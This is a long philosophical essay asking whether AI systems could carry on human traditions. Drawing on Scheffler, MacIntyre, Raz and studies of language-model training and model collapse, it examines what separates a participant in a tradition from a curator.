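The footnote is also a poor match for AI in one respect. Its new species appears suddenly, whereas humans would have made Danaher's offspring on purpose, to carry on their projects. Scheffler says that a lot would depend on what the new species was like and "how its history was related to ours". Having been made by humans for this purpose is a much closer relation than sharing a planet, and it might make the future feel somewhat less like a roomful of strangers.

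### Heirs that feel nothing

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed AI heirs as a last resort. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes their plan as a kind of insurance policy, under which AI systems would succeed us if runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic wiped us out. Lavazza and Vilaça regard extinction as a tragedy and want successors that would preserve much of what is valuable in human life.

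They also seem to allow that the successors might have no subjective experience and yet be psychologically continuous with particular people, through a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires. Erler finds this strange but coherent, as long as a mental state is just whatever plays a certain role in a system. If that is true, and if such continuity is what makes someone the same person over time, a human could survive the extinction of humanity as an unconscious machine.

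Erler asks whether the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction, but concedes that it would be irresponsible to have no fallback. The more serious doubt is about how good the resulting world would be. Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we used them to become brilliant at chess or to finish a novel that nobody would consciously read. Erler then imagines a world in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious being to notice. Erler doubts that knowledge and achievement would be worth much if nobody experienced anything, though some philosophers hold that they are good whether or not anyone experiences them.

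A Talmud teacher who hopes for students has a reason to share this doubt. She presumably wants them to get from a difficult page what she got from it. If they feel nothing, they may write excellent commentary, but she won't have passed on the pleasure of understanding the page.

This objection challenges the worth of what the heirs do. It doesn't prove that the tradition has ended, because humans can also keep up a tradition after it has lost most of what was good about it. The objection would prove more if the emotions Scheffler includes in valuing have to be felt. In that case, unconscious heirs couldn't value the Talmud at all, and on his account valuing is a large part of what holds a tradition together.

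### Could an AI be one of us?

Even if only humans can carry on human traditions, some AI systems might qualify if they could be human in a wider sense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "we" are when people worry that AI might make us extinct, and whether an AI could ever be one of us.

According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, so a non-biological system can't be one of us. Sauchelli considers widening the group to include species that evolve from ours, and biological organisms that count as our "cultural successors" because they can appreciate and develop what we have made. This wider group still excludes non-biological systems.

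Psychological theories hold that each of us is a mind or a self rather than an organism. On these theories, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what a mind requires. If the relevant mental states need a living brain, ordinary computers are excluded. If functionalism is true, a mental state is whatever does a certain job in a system, so an AI with the right states could be one of us. A future with only such AIs might not count as our extinction. Sauchelli doubts that any AI, at least of the current kind, is one of us, because he isn't yet convinced that the laws of nature allow a digital system to have our kind of consciousness.

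In one of Sauchelli's examples, the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with non-biological material, until only their nervous systems or the upper parts of their brains are left. Sauchelli thinks that an animalist would have to call this extinction. But if two study partners went through the process over ten years and kept arguing about the Talmud throughout, it would be bizarre to say that they had dropped out of the tradition at some point during the process. Even if animalism is right about what we are, a tradition can apparently continue without human organisms. The example doesn't show that someone who was never human could join.

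Being one of us would not make an AI a member of any particular tradition, since most people have never read any of the Talmud or played a reel.

Some people simply want their successors to be human. Sauchelli discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who includes human bodies in her definition of humanity because it may matter to us that those who survive and achieve things have human bodies. He isn't persuaded, and wants a good reason why this bodily kinship should matter before it guides practical choices, such as which policies to adopt.

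The same demand applies to Scheffler's view that human survival matters apart from shared values. Elsewhere in the lectures he defends people who want to be remembered after death, saying it is unclear on what basis anyone could criticise them if they make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief. The same reasoning would apply to the fiddler who wants human successors, but her wish is not evidence that AI players would be playing something other than Irish music.

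### Shared values and descended values

Danaher defines our heirs as sharing our values, but real heirs would change them, as human heirs always have. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) allows for this in a parenthesis while summarising Scheffler: people hope later generations will preserve their values, or perhaps other values that are at least "causal descendants" of theirs.

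Causal descent alone doesn't make new values part of a tradition. A boy whose teachers beat him through years of religious lessons might grow up to campaign against all religion. His values descend causally from theirs, but he isn't carrying on their tradition. The new values also have to come from attempts to preserve and extend the old ones, as they do in Scheffler's custodial chain.

Cholbi's developed argument concerns an outlook on which this history doesn't matter. Suppose someone believes that only experiences have value and that people should bring about as much value as they can. She can support traditions, but only as means to something that would be just as valuable at any other time. Cholbi argues that such a person has as much reason as Scheffler to hope that humanity survives. But she has no reason to care whether the beings who enjoy reels in the future learned them from anyone.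 If creatures in another galaxy invented the same music and enjoyed it as much, that would be equally good. In her view, Lavazza and Vilaça's heirs would have no value in themselves if they had no experiences.

Altshuler thinks that continuity matters a great deal and that being human is not enough. If our culture died out and an unconnected one replaced it, the new people wouldn't personalize the future for us. If they also had no interest in our projects, they would leave our lives without meaning. Altshuler points out that the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, writing about nuclear war in 1961, didn't consider how much better things would be if other people eventually resettled the United States.

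Altshuler also draws on Simone de Beauvoir, for whom every project is a "point of departure" that other people are free to build on or ignore. Rabbis teach the Talmud in the hope that others will continue to study it, but those others might refuse. If engineers made heirs that could not lose interest, a rabbi might feel that he had acquired tools rather than students. Danaher's offspring need not be like this, since human parents also try to pass on their values, and most of their children can still reject those values.

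Altshuler recognises that nationalists make a similar point about continuity when they say immigrants will swamp their culture. He answers that immigrants usually merge gradually with the people already there, who can contribute to the newcomers' lives. AI systems could join a tradition in a similar way, by learning reels at sessions with human players who corrected the systems' mistakes and occasionally picked up a good variation from them. Systems that started only after the last player had died could learn from recordings, but they would have nobody to tell them when they got a tune wrong.

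## What separates a participant from a curator?

Players at a session will correct a beginner who gets a tune wrong. They may do the same for a folklorist who has come only to write the tunes down, so accepting correction doesn't by itself make someone a participant. The beginner might also differ from the folklorist in what she values, in whether she takes the tradition's demands as addressed to her, in what she gains by playing, or in how the other players treat her. These four tests often agree, but for some people they come apart. Five examples will show how:

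- A soprano who doesn't believe in God sings at Mass in a cathedral choir every Sunday.
- An anthropologist joins in the rites of the village she is studying.
- A woman converted to Judaism a month ago.
- A six-year-old boy is growing up in an observant Jewish home.
- A guide at a Jewish museum, who isn't Jewish himself, knows more about the festivals than most of the Jews who visit.

### Valuing

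On Scheffler's account, a person who values something normally believes it is valuable, is open to emotions about it, feels that those emotions are merited, and treats certain facts about it as reasons to act.

In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) applies this to opera. Someone who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile. She is ecstatic at the finale of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather stops a performance. These feelings don't embarrass her, and she gives the opera some priority when she makes plans.

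Many people believe something is valuable without caring about it. Kubala points out that a person can judge any number of things valuable but has limited time and feeling to give to them. Someone can think the Icelandic sagas are great literature without caring about them, and this needn't be irrational or half-hearted.

The museum guide may have more than the belief. If a burst pipe threatened the museum's oldest Torah scroll, he would be distressed, think his distress was merited, and stay all night to move the scroll. He might feel similarly about Judaism as a whole, and give money to help it survive. Yet the approach of Passover gives him no reason to clear the bread out of his own kitchen. Scheffler's fourth condition doesn't specify which facts a person has to treat as reasons, so a devoted curator can meet all four conditions. When the tradition calls for an act, a participant must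 also treat that fact as a reason to do it herself.

It is hard to tell what the soprano values. Kubala suggests a way to find out, using an imaginary man called Rafael. Rafael considers professional sport a waste of time until he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts following the German players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and thinks his frustration is appropriate. He might value football, or only the excitement of the tournament. Kubala would look at whether he still follows matches once the crowds have gone. If he does, he probably values football.

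Similarly, the soprano could sing the same Mass in a concert hall. If she missed nothing, she probably values the music alone, but if the performance felt empty, she may value the worship more than she admits. The anthropologist will find out what she values when she has finished her book and no longer needs to attend the rites.

Rafael may go on insisting that football is worthless. Kubala concludes that a person can value something without believing it valuable, which would make Scheffler's first condition unnecessary. One could object that Rafael must hold the belief without realising it. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this hidden belief would be Rafael's feelings and behaviour, so those would still be more basic to valuing than the belief. The six-year-old loves the Sabbath candles, hurries home for them and is upset if he misses them. He probably has no opinion on whether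 they are valuable, but if Kubala is right, he can still value them.

### Advice from an outsider

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a social rule involves more than regular behaviour, because members of the group also accept the rule and criticise people who break it. Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* that a person takes the internal point of view if she accepts a rule as binding and treats it as a reason for her own action. An observer who doesn't accept the rule can still report that people stop at red lights, or that they think they ought to.

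Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, noticed that outsiders can do something in between. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes his example. An Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinic law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him that he should do such and such. Both men know that the Catholic is stating what Orthodox Judaism requires, not what he thinks his friend ought to do. Raz calls this a detached statement.

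A detached statement closely resembles an insider's advice. In another of Raz's examples, a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. He means to help his friend decide what to eat, not just to report what vegetarians believe. On Carpentier's reading of Raz, the speaker of a detached statement adopts a point of view without sharing it. A fellow vegetarian could give the same warning, but she would be endorsing the rule. A language model could also print the sentence, and the sentence alone wouldn't show whether the model endorsed the rule.

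Philosophers disagree about what exactly such a speaker is claiming. McBride thinks that the Catholic's advice amounts to this:

> You ought: if you intend to act as Orthodox Judaism requires, to do such and such.

The "ought" covers the whole conditional, so the friend can comply either by doing the act or by giving up the intention. McBride words it this way to avoid claiming that if you intend to act as Orthodox Judaism requires, then you ought to do the act. That claim would let people create obligations for themselves just by forming intentions, so anyone who intended to be a serial killer would be obliged to murder several people. Carpentier notes that Raz himself regarded detached statements as made on the assumption that the norm is valid, not as conditionals.

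If McBride is right, the Catholic has no complaint when his friend decides to stop being Orthodox. He gave advice on how to carry out a plan, and his friend has dropped the plan. A rabbi who had given the same advice would have a complaint, because she thinks her friend ought to keep the law whether or not he still intends to.

Raz's example also shows that expertise doesn't make someone a participant, since the participant has to ask a man who isn't one for the answer. Similarly, the convert may get the blessings in the wrong order and ask the museum guide to correct her, but she is the participant because she is trying to do what the law requires of her.

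The soprano's point of view depends on the rule. She speaks as someone who accepts the rule when she says that the altos must come in more softly, but she is making a detached statement when she reminds a Catholic friend to fast before communion.

### Sweets for playing chess

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, socially established form of cooperative activity. Participants gain goods internal to the activity by trying to meet the standards of excellence that partly define it. Over time, they extend both their ability to excel and their ideas of what the activity is for. He counts chess, farming and architecture as practices, but not noughts and crosses, planting turnips or bricklaying.

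MacIntyre explains internal goods with the example of a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers the child some sweets for each game and extra sweets for winning, so the child plays to win. But as long as the child wants only the sweets, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually come to want things that only games like chess can provide, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. Cheating would then deprive the child of what made the game worth playing.

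Sweets are an external good, since people can get them in many other ways. People can gain internal goods only by taking part in the practice, and only people with experience of it can judge those goods. The museum guide can explain that a page of Talmud rewards hours of argument, but he has to take other people's word for it. The anthropologist may be better placed, and may have joined the dancing to learn what she couldn't learn by watching. The soprano gains the internal goods of choral singing, though a believer in the next pew might say that she still misses the purpose of the Mass.

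The convert and the boy have gained few internal goods so far, and MacIntyre's account explains why this doesn't count against them. He says people can't enter a practice without accepting the authority of the best standards others have achieved, even though those standards remain open to criticism. Someone new to music who won't admit that she is a poor judge of it will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. Learners therefore must take a lot on trust. *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, an essay in First Things, reports his stronger claim that people become rational only by taking part in a rational community based on practices. He compares the change this requires to a conversion, and studies the case of Edith Stein, a philosopher from a Jewish family who became a Catholic nun.

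Members who have learned the standards can go on to dispute them. Waggish's blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* quotes a passage from *After Virtue* in which MacIntyre writes that a tradition in good order consists partly of an argument about its own goods. The life of a hospital, for example, includes a continuing argument about what good medicine is. MacIntyre calls a tradition "Burkean", after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, when its members have stopped arguing and simply revere what they inherited, and he thinks such a tradition is always dying or dead.

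Rabbinic study fits this description very well, since a page of Talmud is a record of people disagreeing. MacIntyre's claim is less convincing about traditions whose members prize exact repetition. The claim also describes a community as a whole, not each member. A nun who has sung the same psalms for fifty years without forming a view about them is surely a participant.

Curators have a reason to leave things as they found them, and participants often don't. A restorer who improved the wording of a medieval manuscript would be doing her job badly, but a rabbi does his job well when he finds a better reading of a difficult law.

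Sincerely valuing a practice can't make up for losing its standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* retells the imaginary catastrophe that opens *After Virtue*. Mobs blame scientists for a series of environmental disasters, wreck the laboratories and burn the books, and the government imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later generations try to revive science from charred pages and half-remembered theories. They talk as if they were doing science, but they have no agreed way to settle conflicts between their theories. They value science and speak about it from the internal point of view, but they aren't doing what scientists did before the catastrophe.

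### Standing among other members

Kumar notes that for Scheffler, participants in a tradition recognise one another as such, and their public rites and celebrations strengthen this recognition. Kumar also draws on Scheffler's view that if two people value their personal relationship for its own sake, each has reason to take the other's needs into account and can reasonably expect the other to do the same. Something similar probably holds among members of a tradition. A mourner who needs ten people for a prayer can expect more of the members of his synagogue than of the museum guide.

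Members also reproach one another for breaking the tradition's rules, but they rarely reproach outsiders. The guide may correct a visitor who confuses two festivals, and she may correct him about a date, but she wouldn't reproach him for eating bread at Passover. The boy's parents do reproach him, gently, and other members will soon feel free to do the same to the convert. The villagers probably laugh at the anthropologist's mistakes. If they one day got as angry with her as with a neighbour, she would have reason to think her position had changed.

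Some members also have the authority to revise the tradition. A fiddler can propose a new variation by bringing it to a session, and the others accept it by playing it. A respected rabbi can offer a new ruling, but a guide who thinks a festival should be two days shorter is only giving an outsider's opinion. The boy has no such authority yet, and many adults never acquire much. Individuals can participate without it, but if nobody had it, the tradition could hardly carry on the argument that MacIntyre describes.

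Recognition can't settle the question alone, because communities sometimes withhold it for bad reasons. For centuries, most Jewish communities kept women out of Talmud study. A woman who had secretly learned from her father's books, and who worked at the problems as seriously as her brothers did, would have been taking part in rabbinic study whether or not anyone admitted it. Recognition can also go to the wrong person. A spy who lived for years in a monastery might have the trust of every monk and privately regard the prayers as part of his cover. (Formal rules of membership, such as the requirements for conversion, are another matter.)

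### Comparing the five people

| Person and tradition | Values it? | Treats its demands as reasons? | Gains its internal goods? | Has standing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soprano, choral music | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soprano, Catholic worship | Perhaps in part | Mostly not | Some | As a singer |
| Anthropologist, village rites | Perhaps only for her research | Not for their own sake | Some | As a guest |
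| Convert, Judaism | Yes | Yes | A few so far | Yes, but new |
| Boy, Judaism | In part | Increasingly | A few so far | Yes, without authority to revise |
| Guide, Judaism | Often, from outside | No | Hardly any | No |

The soprano has two rows because one performance can belong to two traditions. She is a participant in choral music but probably not in Catholic worship.

The convert and the boy are both participants, although she valued Judaism before any Jewish community accepted her, while he had a place in one from birth and is only now learning to value it. A test based only on standing in the community would have excluded her until the day she converted, and one based on mature conviction would exclude him for years.

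The anthropologist is the hardest case. She may dance well and enjoy it, and the villagers may be fond of her, yet she may plan to stop when her research grant runs out. As long as she takes part in the rites only because her research requires it, she resembles the child who plays for sweets. But years of taking part might change her reasons without her noticing exactly when.

Participants differ from curators mainly in treating the tradition's demands as reasons for their own conduct. The convert and the boy do this with little knowledge and few internal goods, and the woman with her father's books did it without recognition. The guide doesn't, although he knows the tradition and is even fond of it. But MacIntyre's catastrophe suggests that a participant must also be open to correction by standards she didn't invent. Otherwise she could sincerely follow what she takes to be the tradition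 while doing something quite different.

Participation comes in degrees, because most of what it involves also comes in degrees. Scheffler describes three ways people's activities might come to matter less to them if they knew the world would soon end. Their reasons for an activity may seem weaker, their emotional investment may fade, and they may lose some of their belief that it is worthwhile. Each of these may also disappear altogether. People who lose their faith may go through the same changes, though not necessarily all at once. A woman might stop believing in the commandments years before she can eat pork without discomfort. Kumar reports Scheffler's view that people who leave the tradition they grew up in feel a sense of loss and remain different from people who never belonged to it.

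However, knowing more about a tradition doesn't make someone more of a participant in it. The guide could study the festivals for another thirty years and be no more of a participant than he is today.

### Members who go through the motions

One objection is that the valuing test is too strict. In almost any congregation, some people recite the prayers without paying attention, and others come to please a husband or to meet customers. If only people who value a tradition can participate in it, many lifelong members are no more participants than the museum guide is. It would also be unfair to require newcomers to value the tradition when the community doesn't require this of its own members.

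Some of these people pass the test after all. Scheffler's conditions mostly concern what a person is disposed to feel and do, not what she feels at the moment. A man who was bored by this morning's service may still be heartbroken if the synagogue closes. Kubala's argument suggests that members who openly scoff may pass too. He describes a viewer who won't call a trashy television show good, but looks forward to it, would be sad if the channel cancelled it, and thinks that sadness would be appropriate. A man who calls religion superstition but attends every week may value his synagogue in the same way.

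The man who comes to meet customers is different, because he would happily move to a golf club if he could meet as many customers there. Kubala says that people who value something only as a means would give it up without a sense of loss if they could get the same benefits elsewhere.

Carpentier explains that Raz distinguished strong acceptance of a norm, which is a moral commitment to it, from weak acceptance, which rests on a person's own preferences or self-interest. Raz regarded weak acceptance as insincere. Hart disagreed because he thought people could accept rules for non-moral reasons, including tradition. A judge, for instance, may apply the law because that is what judges have long done. *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007) defends Hart's view that accepting a legal norm needn't mean endorsing it morally.

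On either view, the man who wants customers isn't a curator. Carpentier notes that an insincere commitment differs from a detached statement. When this man tells his son to pray, he speaks as a member, and his son can accuse him of hypocrisy. Nobody could accuse Raz's Catholic of that, who never pretended to share the commitment. So a person can belong to a tradition, and be accountable to its other members, without valuing it. This man is a participant in a thin sense at best, since he acts on the tradition's demands only when they are good for business.

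A tradition can survive having members like him because other members do value it. Hart's account of law is partly comparable. In a developed legal system, officials have to accept the basic criteria for which rules are valid, but ordinary citizens needn't accept every rule. In a small group without officials, a rule of etiquette exists only if the members generally accept it. Rabbinic Judaism has teachers and judges who could keep it going among many lukewarm members, but a pub session with eight players might not survive losing the two who care most.

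If every member were only going through the motions, the tradition would be at risk, though it might not end at once. Each member might keep coming because he thought the others were sincere. Their children might come to believe what the parents had only pretended to believe, as a child who starts playing chess for sweets may come to love the game. In some Jewish communities, teachers used to give a boy honey to lick off the letters on his first day of study, but somebody has to understand what such a reward is for. If nobody did, and no child discovered it, people would be keeping up what Scheffler calls a collective habit, and they would have little reason to continue once it became inconvenient. AI systems that carried on alone after the last human member would be in the same position if none of them valued the tradition, because nobody else would be left who did.

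## Does training on human culture hand a tradition on?

A child in an observant home lives through about fifty Sabbaths a year. A language model is trained on text instead, which may include more writing about the Sabbath than any rabbi could read. Whether the model has received what the child receives depends on how much of a tradition text can convey, and on what a learner goes through besides reading.

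### Learning beside someone who knows

Jade carvers, potters and weavers have traditionally learned by apprenticeship. A newcomer watches, does small jobs and gradually takes on more responsibility, a pattern that the learning theorists Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger called legitimate peripheral participation. In *From Craft Practice to Aesthetic Cognition Transmission*, Yuan (2026) points out that recordings of a craft capture only part of what the apprentice learns. A film can show the order of a carver's cuts, but not what she noticed in the stone that made her change direction.

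The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because experts often can't put all of it into rules or descriptions. An apprentice can still learn it, since a master can say "not like that" the moment the apprentice's hand goes wrong.

The tradition of rebuilding the shrine at Ise in Japan lets carpenters pass on their skill in person. They rebuild it about every twenty years as a religious act, and the interval is short enough that someone who was an apprentice on one shrine can help direct work on the next and teach apprentices of his own. Drawings could preserve the design for much longer than timber lasts, but they wouldn't teach anyone to feel whether a joint is tight enough.

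Skills can disappear when people stop teaching one another. Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Joseph Henrich documented small, isolated populations that lost their ancestors' technologies after the networks that passed on complex skills broke down.

People, like machines, receive traditions indirectly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) observes that cultural content always takes some outward form on its way from one mind to another, such as speech, a diagram or a physical demonstration. An apprentice can learn a master's skill only through what he sees, hears and touches. But he has more ways to take it in than a reader does, and his teacher can check how he has understood the lesson.

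### What training passes on

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about who says what to whom.

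A model that predicts the Talmud well must in some way capture how the rabbis argued, for example that a challenge usually gets an answer. But the model is also pretrained on essays by people who thought the Talmud was a waste of time. The rabbis have no special authority over the model at this stage, because their writings affect it in the same way as everyone else's.

Developers then train the model on feedback. In the best-known method, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

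Training on human feedback resembles apprenticeship more than pretraining does, because someone responds to what the learner has done. But raters usually follow a company's guidelines, so they are more likely to mark an answer down for being unhelpful than for misreading Rashi. A rabbinical academy could supply the raters instead, and then members of the tradition would be correcting the model.

Much of what members of a tradition pass on to each other never enters the training data. The mathematicians Thurston describes wave their hands at a blackboard, and usually nobody records it. Written versions of a reel often give the notes without the bowing. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) add in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that language models entirely lack smell, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are, even when they can process images or sound. On their account,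 any experience that models do have carries no real stakes because it excludes harm and mortality.

But people write down more of the process than this suggests. The Talmud largely records rabbis correcting one another, and fiddlers argue on internet forums about how a tune should go.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can pass concepts to each other in words. One model receives a definition, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and uses it to mark a set of texts. A second model sees the marked texts but not the definition, and writes its own. The first model then marks new texts under each definition, and the researchers compare the two sets of marks. They did this for about 1,200 concepts in eight domains, improved the wording of the definitions, and used models of different sizes to estimate what models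 of unlimited capacity could achieve.

Models passed on concepts that depend on local patterns, such as the surprise ending. Stronger models might also pass on concepts that depend on a whole text, such as the coherence of a story's world. But for some concepts, such as "comic voice", the curve levelled off too low. These concepts tended to involve awareness of identity and social groups, and giving examples helped little. Yet people agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts on which the models were stuck.

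People evidently share something here that the models couldn't pass to one another, which is roughly what one would expect of tacit knowledge. But the agreement doesn't show how people acquired it, and an estimate for unlimited models could easily be wrong. The experiment also tested messages between models that had finished training, but a model might pick up comic voice from a million jokes during pretraining and, like many comedians, be unable to explain it.

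### A library or a learner?

Farrell and colleagues classify large models as cultural and social technologies, and think it is a mistake to compare them with learners at all. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have accumulated. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, coordinate people by compressing what they know. For example, a buyer who knows the price of tin can make a sensible decision without knowing anything about mines.

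On their account, large models combine these functions. They summarise an immense body of human writing, losing some detail, and let people rework the summary on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* calls the user's sense of dealing only with a machine an illusion, because a collection of people is behind it.

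If this is right, a model that can reproduce the whole of rabbinic literature has inherited it no more than a library has. A student could use the model to learn from dead scholars, and the tradition would pass from those scholars to the student through the model. This could continue only as long as there were students left to receive the tradition.

The argument relies on the models lacking abilities that people have. People perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs and form new goals, and imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models have no conception of truth and simply sample and generate text. That describes a text generator better than it describes the agents that developers now build, which run code, observe the result and try again. The four researchers also accept that an artificial system could in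 principle have these abilities, so their argument applies to one kind of system and not to machines in general.

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, argues that a model trained on centuries of judgments has access "to the products of transmission, not to the process". The model has never decided a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited or distinguished from the case before them. Bakshi adds that no system in use by early 2026 took part in the process in the relevant sense, but claims only that the difference "may be structurally significant".

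A law student, like a model, starts with the texts a tradition has produced. She reads cases for years before anyone asks her to decide one, so starting with reading doesn't disqualify a model. But the student can expect to go beyond reading. Tutors mark her essays, judges interrupt her arguments, and if she becomes a judge, other courts may follow her decisions or decline to.

Models already have parts of this. If a judge borrowed an argument from a model and a later court relied on it, the model's argument would have entered the law. Correction is a bigger problem. If a fiddler tells a beginner that he has a reel wrong, the beginner may remember it for life, but the same correction to a chatbot normally lasts only for that conversation, unless the system stores a note or the developer later trains on the exchange. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that developers update the largest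 models only at long intervals because training them is expensive. By the next update, the fiddler's remark would be a tiny part of the training data.

This is how companies currently build and run models, but they could do it differently. A system that attended one session for years and remembered what the players there told it would have much more than the products of transmission.

### Machine culture

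Researchers who study cultural evolution look at how practices vary, how they spread and which of them survive. Han and colleagues argue that AI now plays a part in all of this, under the heading of machine culture:

- **Variation.** An image generator can produce hundreds of designs for an avocado-shaped chair in seconds. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was highly unconventional by human standards.
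- **Transmission.** Language models explain ideas to students and carry them from one group of people to another. Recommender systems influence who meets whom online, and so who learns from whom.
- **Selection.** Ranking algorithms decide which songs and arguments find an audience. People in turn select among models, by rating their answers or by choosing one company's product over another's.

This is a serious challenge to the comparison with a library, because AI systems have invented moves in Go, while a library catalogue only lists what already exists. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, try to keep both ideas. They agree that AI systems are a cultural and social technology rather than humanlike minds, but also call the same model a new actor that is rewriting culture. Evans also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Farrell,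 so the two camps overlap.

The evidence for machine culture shows that AI systems change what people inherit, but not that the systems themselves inherit anything. A flood in a monastery's cellar also selects which manuscripts survive, and a careless copyist introduces variation by accident. Cultural evolution can count such events because it is a theory of how practices change, whatever the cause. Scheffler's custodial chain is narrower because it includes only those who have undertaken to preserve and extend something.

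Machine culture might even stop a tradition from developing. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that models will preserve present-day norms and biases, because developers train them on today's culture, people use them worldwide, and the resulting text goes into training the next models. Rabbis who relied on such models might find it harder to notice a reading that nobody had proposed before.

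### What would a new generation be?

Human traditions have generations because people die and newborns don't know any tradition. AI systems don't have to die, and they can start work with a great deal of knowledge. At least three things could count as a new generation of AI.

A new instance is the least convincing candidate. An instance is one running copy of a model, such as the copy handling a single conversation. A company can run a million instances at once, all with the same weights, so an older instance has little to teach a newer one. It is more like the same fiddler on another evening than like her pupil. But if instances kept a shared record of their rulings on new questions of Jewish law, later ones would receive something from earlier ones that training hadn't given them.

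A new model has different weights from the last one and may respond differently to the same page, but its developers usually train it on much of the same human writing. This makes it more like a younger student who uses the same library than like the earlier model's pupil.

A model is most like a pupil when it learns from its predecessor's output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines a generation as one step in which a model produces text and the next model trains on it. In practice, developers may train a new model on both human writing and text from older models, and may also use older models to grade its answers.

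None of these definitions requires the older system to go away. A company could store a model's weights and run it again a century later, so the model, like Danaher's long-lived offspring, might have little need for pupils. A custodial chain would require newer systems to receive something that older ones had set out to preserve for them.

### Chains of models

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made "model collapse" widely known. When models train on earlier models' output, rare material disappears, variety shrinks and the output eventually degenerates. Sampling alone can start the process. Suppose a turn of phrase occurs in one passage in 100,000, and each model generates 50,000 passages to train the next. If the passages are independent, there is about a 61% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The next model then isn't trained on it, and the phrase is lost unless a later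 model reinvents it.

Some later research was more encouraging. Guo and colleagues review work from 2024 in which keeping the old data and adding new data to it protected models from collapse. They also cite findings from 2025 that even a small fraction of machine-made text can cause a strong form of collapse, and that the outcome depends heavily on how well someone verifies the text. Another team counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

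Guo and colleagues ran their own chains of ten generations with two fairly small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They began with 50,000 passages, mostly human writing. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 new passages for training the next model. Some chains used all the new passages. Others used a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest on three tests: whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether it was consistent, and whether it kept its meaning when summarized. The researchers ran each version five times.

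One of their measures, systematicity, is how reliably sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" do. The LLaMA results show how much the filter mattered:

| Measure | At the start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, best 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
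| Regular forms among English test verbs | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Regular forms among German test verbs | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Without a filter, systematicity rose to 0.47 by the third generation before it fell. Keeping a random 70% of the text gave 0.33 at the end, which was not significantly better than keeping everything. The researchers had to discard the text that communicated badly, because discarding text at random wasn't enough.

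The unfiltered chains lost rare things first. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, compared with nearly nine for basic sentence structures. Losses like these would badly damage rabbinic study, because the Talmud is full of rhetorical questions and carefully records minority opinions that the rabbis rejected.

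People also simplify what they pass on. The models' preference for regular forms closely matched a curve from earlier research on human language. Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, the answers had settled into a straight, rising line, whatever relationship the first person had seen. A mathematical result explains why. If each learner combines the evidence with the same prior expectations and then produces the next learner's evidence, the chain tends towards those expectations. A long chain that nobody corrects may therefore preserve the learners' expectations rather than what the founders wanted to hand down.

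Human traditions include correction, and the filter is a crude version of it. But it selects for clear communication, so it protects other things only by accident. Irregular English verb forms still declined by about 15% in the filtered chains, compared with 43% in the unfiltered ones. A filter for rabbinic study would have to favour good objections that lost the argument, and somebody would have to be able to recognise them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter only scores the text, whereas a partner in a dialogue could reply.

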